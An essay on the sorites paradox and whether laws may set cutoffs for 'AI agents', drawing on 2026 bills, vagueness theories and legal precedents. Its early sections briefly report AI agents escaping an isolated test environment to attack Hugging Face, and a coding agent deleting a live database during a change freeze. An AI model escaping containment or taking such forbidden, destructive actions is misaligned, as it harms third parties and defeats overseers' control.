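# The Sorites Argument Against Agency Thresholds, and How Law Draws Lines on Continua

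## Degrees of agency, legal cutoffs and the paradox of the heap

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by acting on the world. On many accounts it is a matter of degree, so a dog has more of it than a bacterium, and an adult human has more than a dog. According to the sorites argument against agency thresholds, if agency grows by steps too small to matter, any cutoff between agents and non-agents looks arbitrary. Some people conclude that no rule should rest on such a cutoff. (The name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for heap, because the oldest version of the argument concerns grains in a heap.) Yet law routinely sets cutoffs on continuous scales. People gain the right to vote at a set age, drivers break the law at a certain level of blood alcohol, and some AI developers take on extra duties when they train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power.

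### Legislators look for a definition

The argument became a practical matter in 2026, when American legislators began writing bills about AI agents, roughly AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In July, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites a follow-up investigation that attributed the attack to about 700 agents. By September, Congress had several bills on the subject (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). One of them, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency write standards to help organizations track "every AI agent operating on their systems", according to Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office (*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Compiling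 such an inventory requires deciding which programs count as AI agents.

A bill about agents can leave open what counts as one. The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, defines a "custodial user agent" as a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform. The definition covers who must authorize the software and on what terms, but not what makes the software an agent.

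The June 2026 version of California's Senate Bill 1106 counted an AI system as "agentic" only if it was stochastic (its behavior involves an element of chance) and could do three things: work toward multistep or abstract goals by breaking up or delegating tasks, take actions such as running code or making purchases, and reach outside the network or command shell in which it or its user operated. If two copies of a program met all the other conditions and differed only in that one could send traffic outside its network, only that copy would be agentic under this text.

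The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, made much the same complaint. *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the group's point that systems "may exhibit one or more hallmarks of agency to varying degrees", and that requiring all three abilities therefore excludes systems that most experts would call agentic. But the group's own proposal has the same problem. It joins the abilities with "or" where the bill had "and", which widens the class considerably, but it also requires "multiple coordinated AI agents". Read literally, the proposal covers two cooperating agents but excludes a single agent that does the same work alone.

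The committee's staff thought the June text "neither simple nor broad" and sketched an alternative covering systems of "one or more agents" that act "autonomously or semi-autonomously" toward complex objectives. This version avoids treating nearly identical systems differently only because it has no sharp cutoff. Whoever applies it must work out how much autonomy counts as semi-autonomy, and must already know what an agent is.

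The committee eventually adopted new wording from the bill's author, which depends on whether a system adjusts its behavior "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent". This wording too allows awkward pairs, such as a shopping program that asks its user before every purchase and another that asks only before purchases over five dollars.

The definition would have had little effect at first. The bill would have required one state office to consider agentic AI in a risk analysis and another to list the state's uses of it. But the committee expected the definition to spread to other laws, since California's statutory definition of "artificial intelligence" had reached 13 sections of the state's codes within eighteen months of taking effect. The bill stalled in August, when an Assembly committee held it, according to *SB 1106* (2026) by the legislative tracker GovBuddy.

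### From thermostats to people

The claim that agency comes in degrees can be illustrated by comparing a thermostat, a bacterium, a dog and an adult human. A thermostat senses one quantity, has one response, and keeps to a target that someone else chose. A bacterium swimming toward food does a little more. It compares the concentration of food around it with the concentration a moment ago, and keeps going for longer when the concentration is rising. A dog wants many things, learns new ways to get them, and tries another way when the first one fails. An adult human can save for a retirement forty years away, and can also decide that a goal was a mistake and drop it.

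AI systems fit awkwardly beside this series. A chatbot that answers a question and then stops can write a better plan than any dog could form, but it affects the world only through what its reader does next. The same model acts directly when someone connects it to a browser and a payment card and lets it continue until the job is done. The California committee cites a 2025 case in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes.

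Agency has several components: how many goals a system can pursue, how far ahead it plans, how well it copes with obstacles and how long it goes without human direction. A system can be high on one and low on another. Legal definitions tend to focus on the last component, which they call autonomy. California's existing definition of AI covers any system that "varies in its level of autonomy", and the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose work the committee drew on, describes AI agents as acting with "a degree of autonomy".

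The sorites argument needs a single scale, but this untidiness doesn't block it, because one can vary a single component and hold everything else fixed. A thousand copies of a capable AI system could differ only in how many actions each may take before a person must approve the next. A person approves every click the first copy makes, while the thousandth could book an entire trip or wipe a database before anyone looked. If the first is too closely supervised to count as an agent for a legislator's purposes and the thousandth clearly counts, where in the series do agents begin?

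### The argument and its conditions

Historians usually credit the original puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, but his purpose is unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) records that the ancient Sceptics later used it against the Stoics' claims to knowledge, and that it then drew little interest until the late nineteenth century. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, two founders of modern logic, regarded vagueness as a defect that an ideal language would not have, so they thought logic need not deal with words like "heap". Philosophers returned to the paradox in earnest in the last fifty or sixty years, once they wanted a logic that applied to ordinary language.

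In its conditional form the argument has one starting premise and a very long row of "if" premises:

- (1) One grain of wheat is not a heap.
- (2) If one grain is not a heap, two grains are not a heap.
- (3) If two grains are not a heap, three grains are not a heap.
- And so on, up to:
- (1,000,000) If 999,999 grains are not a heap, a million grains are not a heap.
- Therefore, a million grains are not a heap.

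The sorites argument uses only modus ponens, the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q", repeated 999,999 times. Each premise seems true, but the conclusion is false.

A shorter form swaps the row of conditionals for one general premise. With baldness as the example:

- Someone with one hair is bald.
- For every number *n*, if someone with *n* hairs is bald, then so is someone with *n* + 1 hairs.
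- Therefore, everyone is bald, however many hairs they have.

In symbols, with Φ(*n*) for "someone with *n* hairs is bald", the premises are Φ(1) and ∀*n* (Φ(*n*) → Φ(*n* + 1)), and the conclusion is ∀*n* Φ(*n*). The argument has the form of a proof by mathematical induction. The second premise is the tolerance principle, that a very small difference on the scale never changes whether the term applies. The name follows the philosopher Crispin Wright, who wrote about tolerance in the 1970s. For the thousand AI systems, the principle implies that if a system with *n* actions between approvals is not an agent, a system with *n* + 1 is not an agent either. This is hard to deny in any single case, since few people would defend the view that agency begins with the 413th unsupervised action.

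Rejecting the principle also causes a problem, however. If the first system is not an agent and some later one is, then there must be an earliest agent in the series, and the system just before it, one action short, is not an agent. Ordinary logic therefore seems to require a line between two adjacent systems, where competent speakers refuse to draw one.

An argument has to meet three conditions to be a sorites:

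1. There is a finite series of cases, in order, on a dimension that settles whether the term applies. For baldness this is the number of hairs. (Strictly it is also their length and arrangement, which the example holds fixed, as the AI example holds fixed everything but the approvals.)
2. Neighbors in the series differ slightly or not detectably at all.
3. The term is true of the first case and false of the last.

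The third condition needs care when applied to agency, because even a thermostat may have a tiny amount of it. If it does, a series that starts with a thermostat runs from too little agency for some purpose to enough, rather than from no agency to agency. This is the version that matters to a legislator, and it meets the condition as long as the two ends are clear.

The argument also works backward. Someone with 100,000 hairs is not bald. Losing one hair never makes a person bald. So someone with no hair is not bald. When applied to the AI series, the forward version implies that a law on agents covers nothing, and the backward version implies that it covers even the system whose every click a person approves. The argument supports both conclusions equally, so a skeptic about thresholds can't use it to argue for a narrow law over a wide one. Most theorists of vagueness think the argument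 contains a mistake, though they disagree about which step is wrong and why.

In an informal variant, the "forced march", a speaker has to classify the cases one at a time and can find no good place to change the answer. Philosophers treat this as a thought experiment, but courts can come close to it. Because judges must treat like cases alike, a judge who has held that a system taking ten unsupervised actions is not an agent will struggle to say why a system taking eleven is different.

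### The vocabulary of legal lines

A *cutoff*, or threshold, is a point on a scale at which a legal consequence begins or ends. Under the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, an online service is a "large online platform" if it had more than 50,000,000 American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. A provider whose service peaked at exactly 50,000,000 has no duties under the draft, but with one more customer it would have to open the platform to its users' AI agents.

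A *natural boundary* is a break in the thing itself, such as a jump or a gap, that marks where a line belongs. The border between Texas and Mexico follows one, the Rio Grande, but much of the border between the United States and Canada follows the 49th parallel, where nothing about the ground changes.

A *borderline case* is one in which a term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft, defines artificial intelligence partly by the ability to perform tasks "without significant human oversight". A system whose operator skims a log of its actions once a day is a borderline case of operating without significant oversight.

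Legislators often can't measure the property they care about, so they use a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for it. Voting laws use age in place of political judgment. The network test in the first California text looks like a proxy too, since what a system can connect to is easier to check than how much harm it could cause.

A *rule* fixes the test in advance, while a *standard* leaves it to judgment in each case. Warner's draft uses both. Under one rule, when a platform turns an agent away on security grounds, the agent's provider has 14 days to fix the problem. The number is in brackets, which usually means it is still open. The draft also sets a standard by requiring the agent to act with the care of an "ordinarily prudent person", but nobody can tell from the text alone what that means for software.

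Rules that rely on proxies err in two ways. *Underinclusion* means missing cases the rule was meant to cover. The word "stochastic" would have caused this in California by exempting equally risky systems that involve no chance. *Overinclusion* means covering cases outside the rule's purpose. California's later wording would probably have put a program that reorders printer paper on the same inventory as one that manages a reservoir.

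### Two questions about one line

A legislator who asks where agency begins may be asking whether some point on the scale separates agents from everything else. Some philosophers hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can ever locate. A more common view is that there is no fact about which case is the last one a vague word applies to. The difference between these views hardly matters to someone drafting a bill, because neither provides a number to use as a cutoff.

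The other question is whether a law may fix a point anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an everyday sorites from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, in which it makes no difference on any given day whether one does an unwelcome task today or tomorrow. Presumably no fact determines the last acceptable day, but people still set deadlines, without supposing that they have discovered that day. To conclude that no law may fix a point because nothing in the world fixes it, the skeptic needs a further premise, that a law may draw a line only where the world already has one. The 49th parallel is a counterexample to that premise unless the skeptic can explain why borders are different.

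## Testing the argument that graded agency allows no cutoff

A skeptic who thinks that laws may draw lines only where the world already has lines must also show that the world has none for agency. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, makes a detailed biological case for this in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022). He wants a framework for comparing minds of every kind, including cells, animals, robots and mixtures of them. One of its tenets is that no bright line separates true cognition from "just physics". Levin uses "cognition" and "agency" interchangeably, and treats the ability to pursue goals as central to what he calls a Self.

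Levin's argument draws on three kinds of continuity. The most familiar is evolution, in which every thinking animal descends, through a long series of slightly different ancestors, from creatures that could do far less. Levin finds it implausible that parents without true cognition ever had offspring with it. Embryos raise the same problem within one lifetime, since each person begins as a single cell and no moment stands out when a being without preferences becomes one with them.

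The third kind is more recent and comes from engineering. Levin imagines a range of systems. At one end is a person whose brain drives an assistive device through electrodes and a chip, a system that is 95 percent human and 5 percent robotic. At the other end is a robot containing some cultured human brain cells, in the opposite proportions. Engineers could build any mixture in between. Levin writes that no percentage would push a system "over the line", "because there is no such line", then adds in parentheses that at least nobody has proposed a convincing one. The evidence fits this second, much weaker claim better.

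Levin thinks systems have different degrees of agency, and he ranks them by what it takes to change their behavior. Someone has to rework a mechanical clock's parts to change what it does, but only has to change a thermostat's setting. An animal responds to rewards and punishments, and a person may respond to an argument. Levin thinks experiments should decide where a system belongs on this scale by showing which way of treating it gives the most prediction and control for the least effort. He sees no reason to say that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because thermodynamics already explains everything the flask does.

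Bongard and Levin (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, are blunter about yes-or-no questions. Their main example is whether living things are computers. They call the binary view "untenable" and blame it for "numerous pseudo-problems". They argue that something is a computer in a given context to the extent that treating it as one helps an observer predict and control it. They take a similar view of the divisions between machines and life forms, and between real and faked intelligence. They grant in passing that biologists sometimes find discrete criteria convenient, which is important here because legislators also adopt criteria for convenience.

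The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a similar kind of continuity and reached a different conclusion. Pollack (2006), in *Rings and Bridges*, takes this argument from Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves*:

- Every mammal has a mammal for a mother.
- There have been only finitely many mammals.
- But a single mammal would need an endless line of mammal ancestors, so there have never been any mammals.

Dennett took the conclusion to be absurd and asked what had gone wrong. A 2025 essay on the economics site Econlib explains why it doesn't help much to suppose that there was a Prime Mammal, the first of its kind, whose mother was a therapsid (a member of the group from which mammals descend). If ten features define a mammal, someone has to say why there are ten and not eight, and why these ten. Animals with all ten would also have mated with animals that had nine, so for a long time mammals and therapsids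 would have kept giving birth to each other. Dennett's advice was to "quell our desire to draw lines". We don't need to find the first mammal to accept that there are mammals now and once there were none.

So Dennett gives up the sharp origin but keeps the category. On his view a law about mammals is in perfectly good order.

### The argument in five steps

Levin's lesson is for scientists who study minds, and Dennett's is for philosophers who want definitions. Neither lesson is a ban on legal cutoffs. To get that far, a skeptic needs something like this:

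1. *Continuity.* Between a clear non-agent and a clear agent there is, or someone could build, a series of systems in which neighbors differ only very slightly.
2. *Tolerance.* A very small difference never separates an agent from a non-agent.
3. *No natural boundary.* So nothing in the series itself marks a place where agency begins.
4. *Arbitrariness.* So any cutoff is arbitrary, meaning that no reasons fix the exact point.
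5. *No justification.* So no cutoff is justified, and no rule should rest on one.

The first three steps of the argument are about systems and the word "agent". Step 4 is about the reasons for choosing one point over another. Step 5 is the first about what rules may do, and it doesn't follow from the earlier steps without the extra premise that an arbitrary line is never justified. The need for this premise is easy to miss because "arbitrary" in everyday speech already suggests a whim or an abuse of power.

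Levin's hybrids show that engineers could vary a system's ingredients by tiny amounts, but its agency might not vary by tiny amounts along with them. Water warms smoothly and then boils, and a robot that gained brain cells a few at a time might likewise acquire some ability all at once, when enough of the cells had connected. Experiments would have to settle whether this happens, as Levin would presumably agree. Step 1 therefore has to mean that neighbors differ slightly in whatever agency consists of, which is harder to show than that they differ slightly in their parts.

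Step 2 has the opposite fault, because it is stronger than the skeptic needs. If tolerance holds without exception and the series begins with a clear non-agent, then the series contains no agents, and there is nothing to draw a line around. The skeptic needs only the weaker premise that any difference in how people classify two neighbors is arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Diana Raffman proposes almost exactly this as a rule for using vague words. She suspects that the tolerance principle seems true partly because people confuse it with this rule.

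### What theories of vagueness offer a legislator

Philosophers have several detailed theories of what goes wrong in a sorites argument. If one of them also specified where agency begins, it would cast doubt on steps 3 and 4. We can test the theories on the earlier series of a thousand AI systems, in which system *n* may take *n* actions between approvals.

*Epistemicists*, who believe in sharp but undiscoverable boundaries, think that some system is the last non-agent, perhaps number 412, and that the tolerance principle is false. Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of the view, holds that the boundary depends on how people use the word "agent", but in a way too complex for anyone to work out. He argues that the boundary stays hidden because knowledge of this kind requires a margin for error. A person can know that system 412 is not an agent only if its close neighbors aren't agents either.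 Since system 413 is an agent, nobody can know whether 412 is.

Even if legislators knew the exact cutoff, they might have little use for it. It would reflect how people talk about agents, which may have little to do with how much damage unsupervised software can cause. Epistemicism also does little to weaken step 3, because it places the boundary in the meaning of a word and systems 412 and 413 remain just as similar.

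*Supervaluationists* hold that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, called sharpenings. On one sharpening, agency might begin at 50 unsupervised actions, on another at 200, and on another at 413. A statement is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Every sharpening puts a first agent somewhere in the series, so "there is a first agent" is true and the tolerance principle is false. Yet no system is the first agent on every sharpening, so "this is the first agent" is not true of any system. Critics object that an ordinary "there is" statement is true only when some particular thing makes it true.

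Supervaluationism gives a fair picture of how a statute works. A legislature that writes "more than 200 actions" in effect adopts one sharpening. But the theory gives no reason to prefer one number over another within the acceptable range. If all the acceptable sharpenings lay between 20 and 500, a cutoff at 3 or 900 would misuse the word, but the edges of that range are vague too (philosophers call this higher-order vagueness).

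*Degree theorists* let truth itself come in degrees, from 0 for completely false to 1 for completely true. Suppose that "this system is not an agent" is true to degree 1 for the first system and to degree 0 for the thousandth, and that it falls by the same amount, 1/999, at every step. In a standard version of the theory, which goes back to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if P then Q" statement is completely true unless Q is less true than P. In that case it falls short of 1 by the difference. Writing *v* for the degree of truth:

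*v*(if P then Q) = 1 − (*v*(P) − *v*(Q)), when *v*(P) is greater than *v*(Q)

Each premise of the form "if system *n* is not an agent, system *n* + 1 is not an agent" is therefore true to degree 1 − 1/999, or about 0.999. On this version, tolerance is very nearly true, which is a good explanation of why nobody wants to deny any of the premises. But the argument uses 999 of them, and the small losses add up to 999 × 1/999 = 1, just enough to take the conclusion from completely true to completely false.

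This is probably the most natural theory for anyone who already thinks that agency comes in degrees. A legislator would still have to choose the degree of truth that counts as enough, and there is no better reason to choose 0.5 than 0.6. The assigned numbers would also need a defense, because the equal steps between them make the arithmetic easy but no fact about software requires them.

*Contextualists* think that what a vague word covers can shift with the situation, even within one conversation. In Raffman's early version, someone going through the thousand systems will at some point switch from "not an agent" to "agent", much as a viewer suddenly sees the duck in a drawing as a rabbit. After the switch, the previous system looks like an agent too, so the person's verdict changes along the way without their ever treating two neighbors differently at the same time. Raffman therefore holds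 that tolerance applies only when a person compares two systems side by side, not when they judge systems one at a time. A statute has to set the same boundary for every developer, so it can't use one that moves as people examine it.

Weber (2019), in *The relevance of philosophical theories of vagueness to legal interpretation*, tests theories of vagueness on a case from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott. A law forbids playing music in public so loudly that it causes local residents serious distress. A million people organize raves, all with the same music, each imperceptibly quieter than the last. The first organizer is plainly guilty and the last plainly innocent, and a judge must convict or acquit each organizer in between. Weber finds that none of the theories determines where the judge should stop convicting. Contextualism comes closest to helping, because the judge could cite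 a change of context to explain why two adjacent organizers got different verdicts, but it doesn't identify which two. Weber thinks the theories don't provide a cutoff because they describe and explain how people use words, whereas the judge needs to know what to do.

The philosopher Scott Soames thinks the choice of theory does matter for law. Legislators often use vague words to leave hard cases to the courts. Suppose a town bans vehicles from a park and somebody turns up on a skateboard. If the meaning of "vehicle" doesn't settle whether skateboards count, a court can consider the ban's purpose, and allow skateboards if the town wanted less pollution but exclude them if it wanted fewer collisions. If the word has a hidden sharp boundary, Soames argues, the court must instead guess which side skateboards are on, whatever the ban's purpose. The same problem would arise under a law on AI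 agents if a program asked before buying anything but sent email without asking.

Silk, in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, replies that the legislators' purpose may be one of the facts that fix where the hidden boundary lies, so an epistemicist court could still consult that purpose. Weber replies that a court cannot rely on odds about the hidden boundary, since nobody knows how likely it is to fall at any given place. These replies seem sufficient. Even if Soames's argument succeeded, it would not produce a numerical cutoff, because it is about how courts should approach hard cases.

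The theories therefore answer only part of the skeptic's argument. They all reject strict tolerance, but they don't rule out Raffman's weaker rule about neighbors, and none identifies a point that a drafter could copy into a bill.

### Bald tires and birthdays

At least one of the five steps must be wrong, because if they work for agency, they should also work for other vague words in laws, where they lead to false conclusions. In an example Silk adapts from Endicott, a new tire is not bald, and no tire becomes bald by losing one molecule of rubber. It would follow that no tire is ever bald and that nobody can break a law against driving on bald tires. Similarly, the Econlib essay points out that a person aged 17 years and 364 days doesn't change in any meaningful way at midnight. Repeating that reasoning for every later day would imply that nobody ever grows up.

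Asgeirsson makes a related point about slippery slope arguments in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*. Some opponents of abortion argue that if it is permissible at one time, it is permissible slightly later, and so on until just before birth, and conclude that it was never permissible. Asgeirsson shows that every feasible response to the paradox is bad for such arguments, whether one denies that small steps never matter, denies that the reasoning is valid, or accepts the absurd conclusion. Slippery slope arguments can still be respectable when they rest on evidence about what people will probably do after the first step, but then they no longer depend on the sorites.

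A gradualist could accept the conclusion. The philosophers Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler held that words like "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. Because every sorites can also run backward, they had to accept the arguments that these words apply to nothing and reject the arguments that they apply to everything. Levin can hardly say that there are no agents, because he finds some agency in single cells and gene networks.

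The gradualist can give a better reply: nobody believes that a birthday transforms a person, so adulthood at 18 was always a convention and the argument does not undermine it. On this view, the argument was always aimed at the belief that "agent" names a division in nature that scientists might one day find. This is a good answer, and it protects step 3. But it concedes that a conventional line can still serve its purpose, so the gradualist has to give up step 5.

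### Gaps between actual cases

Another reply is that intermediate cases are possible, but many of them don't exist. An essay on essentialism from Edge, an online magazine, says that no *Australopithecus* mother ever gave birth to a *Homo* child, and that if every ancestor had left a fossil, it would be impossible to give species separate names. Separate names work because most of the intermediates are missing, which the essay calls a "fortuitous boon for taxonomists". A law about mammals works for the same reason, since the therapsids that a court would have found hard to classify are extinct.

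There may be similar gaps among minds. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) places natural, artificial and hybrid systems on conceptual maps with three axes each. One map covers animals with nervous systems, robots and software, and its axes are agency, computational complexity and the amount of interaction between agents. The systems on this map form clusters separated by large empty regions. Artificial systems mostly have high computational complexity and low agency, and a wide gap on the agency axis separates them from many animals. Levin is a co-author, so at least one prominent gradualist accepts that actual systems are unevenly spread. A cutoff placed in such a gap would not separate two nearly identical systems, because no actual systems would be close to it.

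But the gap depends on what Solé and colleagues mean by agency. They measure it by how much a system's own choices affect its continued existence. Programs score low because an operator can copy, pause or restart them whatever they choose, whereas an animal can die from a bad choice. A legislator worried about AI agents probably cares more about their ability to pursue goals by acting on the world. A program could manage a company's purchasing capably even if its choices had no effect on its own survival. Their map therefore doesn't show a gap in the kind of agency the legislator would want to regulate.

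The same dispute has arisen about life. In *Is Life Binary or Gradual?*, Malaterre (2024) considers the objection that gradualism is underdetermined, meaning that there is too little evidence to establish it. Biologists know of relatively few things between the clearly lifeless and the clearly living, such as giant viruses whose genomes are more complex than those of some bacteria, and bacteria so reduced that some researchers question whether they are alive. With so few known cases, a real threshold could lie between two of them.

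A gradualist can reply that someone may find or make an entity in that space too, as has happened before. The objector then moves the threshold into one of the smaller remaining spaces, the gradualist looks for something to put there, and the exchange can go on forever. Malaterre suggests two ways to stop it. One is to choose a level of detail that suits the research question, since a chemist trying to build a minimal cell needs finer distinctions than an astronomer looking for life on a distant planet. The other is to accept that each new intermediate narrows the range in which a threshold could lie, so that if there is one, it is not where people first looked. Neither proves that no threshold exists. Malaterre concludes that the question remains open, and that until someone identifies a threshold, any line is conventional.

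The gradualist's argument is stronger for software than for organisms. Nobody can bring back an extinct intermediate such as a therapsid, but a developer can create a missing intermediate by changing the number of actions a system may take before it asks for approval. Solé and colleagues make a similar point about their map of simpler living systems. They think much of its empty space consists of designs that nobody has built yet. A gap can still make a cutoff easy to apply while it lasts, but the cutoff may help to close the gap, because developers who want to avoid the law's duties will have a reason to build systems that fall just below the cutoff.

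### More than one dimension

A sorites argument needs cases arranged in a single order, and the several components of agency may not supply one. Levin himself says that the degree of cognition is shorthand for a collection of capacities, not a single parameter. Malaterre gives an example from biology. A giant virus may store a vast amount of genetic information but can't make everything it needs to copy itself, while a reduced bacterium living inside a host may store less information but make more of its own components. It isn't obvious which of them is more alive. It is just as hard to say whether a chatbot that plans very well but can't act is more of an agent than a simple script that acts all day without planning.

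Some vague words may not fit the sorites pattern. Weber points out that football and Scrabble are both perfect examples of games, although they have little in common. Whether an odd activity counts as a game depends on how closely it resembles clear examples like these, and no meaningful series of small steps leads from it to football or to Scrabble. If "agent" works the same way, there may be no such series for the skeptic to use.

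The gradualist can accept that agency has many dimensions and still answer this objection. A series can vary one component, as the thousand AI systems do, or several in turn, a little at a time, as long as it starts at a clear non-agent and ends at a clear agent. The gradualist can also combine the components into a single score. Malaterre describes a method that rates an entity on each of the capacities typical of life, using a clearly living organism such as the bacterium *E. coli* as the benchmark, and then averages the ratings. A skeptic could apply a sorites argument to the average.

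This answer is partly right, since having several dimensions doesn't create a natural boundary on any of them. If anything, it makes a cutoff more arbitrary, because an average needs weights, and different weights could reverse the order of the virus and the bacterium. Lawmakers who used one overall score for agency would have to choose the weights as well as the cutoff. If they followed accounts of AI agency that give each dimension its own scale, they would have to choose a cutoff on every scale they used. But the skeptic's claim is now narrower than the original. A series in which only the number of unsupervised actions varies can show that there is no obvious stopping point for that number, but it can't show whether, for example, the ability to form plans appears gradually.

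### From no boundary to no cutoff

A good part of the skeptic's argument therefore holds. Nobody has found a natural boundary between agents and other systems, and no theory of vagueness would help a legislator locate one. Such a boundary might still be found, as Malaterre allows for life, but drafters today have to assume that the exact number in a bill will be arbitrary.

The remaining premise is that an arbitrary line is never justified. The main argument for it is that law should treat like cases alike, and any cutoff treats some nearly identical cases differently. But laws without cutoffs do this too. Asgeirsson recounts an example of Endicott's in which the law requires the state to prosecute people "within a reasonable time". If a row of defendants are identical except that each has waited one day longer than the one before, one more day never seems to make a delay unreasonable. But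 the court can't let every case proceed, so at some point it must try one defendant and dismiss the charges against the next, even though the statute doesn't specify a number of days.

Endicott argues that a precise rule can still be arbitrary in another way if it fails to reflect the reasons for having the law. That is a serious objection to a badly chosen number. But it assumes that some numbers reflect those reasons better than others, which a person who accepts step 5 can't say.

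Weber has a different worry about numbers. He thinks legislators who want legal language to match ordinary language shouldn't give everyday words precise definitions, such as defining a child as a person no older than fourteen. By the same reasoning, a bill that defined an "AI agent" as a system that takes more than 200 unsupervised actions would give a familiar word a meaning nobody else uses. The drafters could avoid this by leaving the word out and applying the duty directly to systems that take more than 200 unsupervised actions. The number would be just as arbitrary, but the bill would no longer contain a claim about what agents are.

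In her later work, Raffman distinguishes a boundary from a permissible stopping place. Counting down from age 90, one speaker may stop calling people old at 67 and another at 65, and neither can accuse the other of a mistake. A true boundary would be "legislative", meaning that anyone who stopped elsewhere would be wrong. Ordinary speakers can't turn a stopping place into such a boundary, but a legislature can, at least for legal purposes. If it requires human approval after every 200 actions, a developer who waits until 250 has broken the law, even though 250 would have been an equally permissible stopping place before the law passed. The sorites argument is neither a reason for choosing 200 nor proof that the choice was wrong.

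## Justifying a line that could have been drawn elsewhere

People who call a legal cutoff arbitrary may be making any of three complaints. The law in our earlier example requires a person to approve an AI system's work after every 200 actions. One critic objects that nothing about the system changes at the 200th action. Another agrees that some limit between 100 and 300 makes sense, but sees no reason to choose 200 over 190. A third thinks the number of actions is the wrong thing to measure, because one bank transfer can do more damage than a thousand web searches.

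Lawmakers can defend a threshold of 200 actions while admitting that there is no natural boundary there and that 190 would have done as well. They can't defend it if they also accept the point about bank transfers, because if the number of actions has little to do with the danger, the law burdens developers for nothing, and changing the number to 190 wouldn't help. A wildly wrong number has the same defect, since a limit of ten million actions would be useless for ensuring that a person supervises the system. The line therefore has to serve the law's purpose, but it doesn't have to fall at a natural boundary or be the only good choice.

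### A tax on long loans

All three complaints come up in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisville Gas & Electric Company v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages at 20 cents per $100 of debt, but only when the debt ran for five years or more. The gas company had paid $37,610 in tax, under protest, on $18,805,000 of thirty-year bonds. It had little choice about recording, because under Kentucky law an unrecorded mortgage was invalid against creditors and against later buyers who didn't know about it.

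The company won by five votes to four. Justice George Sutherland, writing for the majority, pointed out that two loans could be identical except that one was due in 60 months and the other in 59, and Kentucky would tax only the longer one. His reasoning didn't depend on this comparison, though it resembles a sorites argument. He accepted that the state could charge less for recording a shorter loan, but objected that it gave some lenders for free the same protection that it made others pay for. He added that a tax on short loans alone would have been just as unconstitutional. On that reasoning, a line at four years or at ten would also have failed, because the length of a loan could not justify a full exemption.

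Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. He wrote that nobody doubts the law may distinguish night from day or childhood from maturity, but that somebody must fix the dividing point or courts must pick it out gradually over many decisions. The point seems arbitrary when looked at by itself, since it might nearly as well be a little to one side. He concluded that because the law needs a point, and neither mathematics nor logic can fix it precisely, courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

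This passage deals only with the choice of number, so Holmes also needed an answer to Sutherland. He suggested that Kentucky wanted to tax large bond issues, which easily escape other taxes, and to spare people who mortgage their houses for small, short loans. The length of the loan was a proxy for this difference. Holmes admitted some doubt about it, but thought if the line was right for most loans, "a possible exception here and there" would not make the law bad.

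In a separate dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis listed other cutoffs that the Court had upheld. One state inspected only mines with six or more workers. Another required a mine to have a washroom only if at least 20 employees asked for one. Railroads could not heat their passenger cars with stoves if they were 50 miles or longer. The justices in *Louisville Gas* disagreed about whether the length of a loan was a sensible basis for the tax, and Sutherland may have been right on that point, since a family with a long mortgage from an ordinary bank would also have paid it. But neither side thought that Kentucky had to prove a five-year cutoff better than one at four years and eleven months.

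### Fourteen days

After the first births from in vitro fertilization, the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984), which the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired, advised the British government on what to allow. The committee recommended making it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilization. Parliament enacted the limit in 1990, and many other countries have adopted it.

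The committee asked directly how people ought to treat an embryo. Its members thought that questions about when life or personhood starts look factual but mix facts with moral judgments, so they did not begin there. They saw development as a continuous process in which each stage depends on the one before, and they found no biological reason to single out a stage beyond which an embryo should not be kept alive. They nevertheless agreed that "some precise decision must be taken" to calm public anxiety.

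The evidence they received offered several candidates:

- Some groups wanted research to stop at the stage when an embryo in the womb begins to implant, around day 6.
- The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Physicians preferred the end of implantation, which falls between days 11 and 13.
- The British Medical Association wanted 14 days.
- The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists wanted 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop.
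- People who thought that only pain mattered could accept a limit a few days before the neural tube, the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord, begins to close on day 22 or 23.

The committee based its choice on the primitive streak, a heaping-up of cells that most authorities dated to about day 15. The streak marks the start of the embryo's individual development and is the latest stage at which identical twins can form. The members wanted research to end before then, and 14 days also suited those who favored a limit at the end of implantation. These reasons support a limit of about two weeks, but they give less support for choosing 14 days over 13. A committee that cared only about pain could have defended a limit of almost three weeks.

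Warnock conceded much of this in 2017. The committee had not picked the number at random, she wrote, but it "might have been a different number, though not very greatly different". She also explained that the committee chose a number because it would be easier to enforce than a limit based on an embryo's stage of development, although stage was closer to what its members cared about. A researcher accused of breaking a stage-based limit could have replied that the embryo was developing unusually slowly, and experts would have had to investigate every case. By contrast, "everyone can count up to 14", and an inspector can check a laboratory's records.

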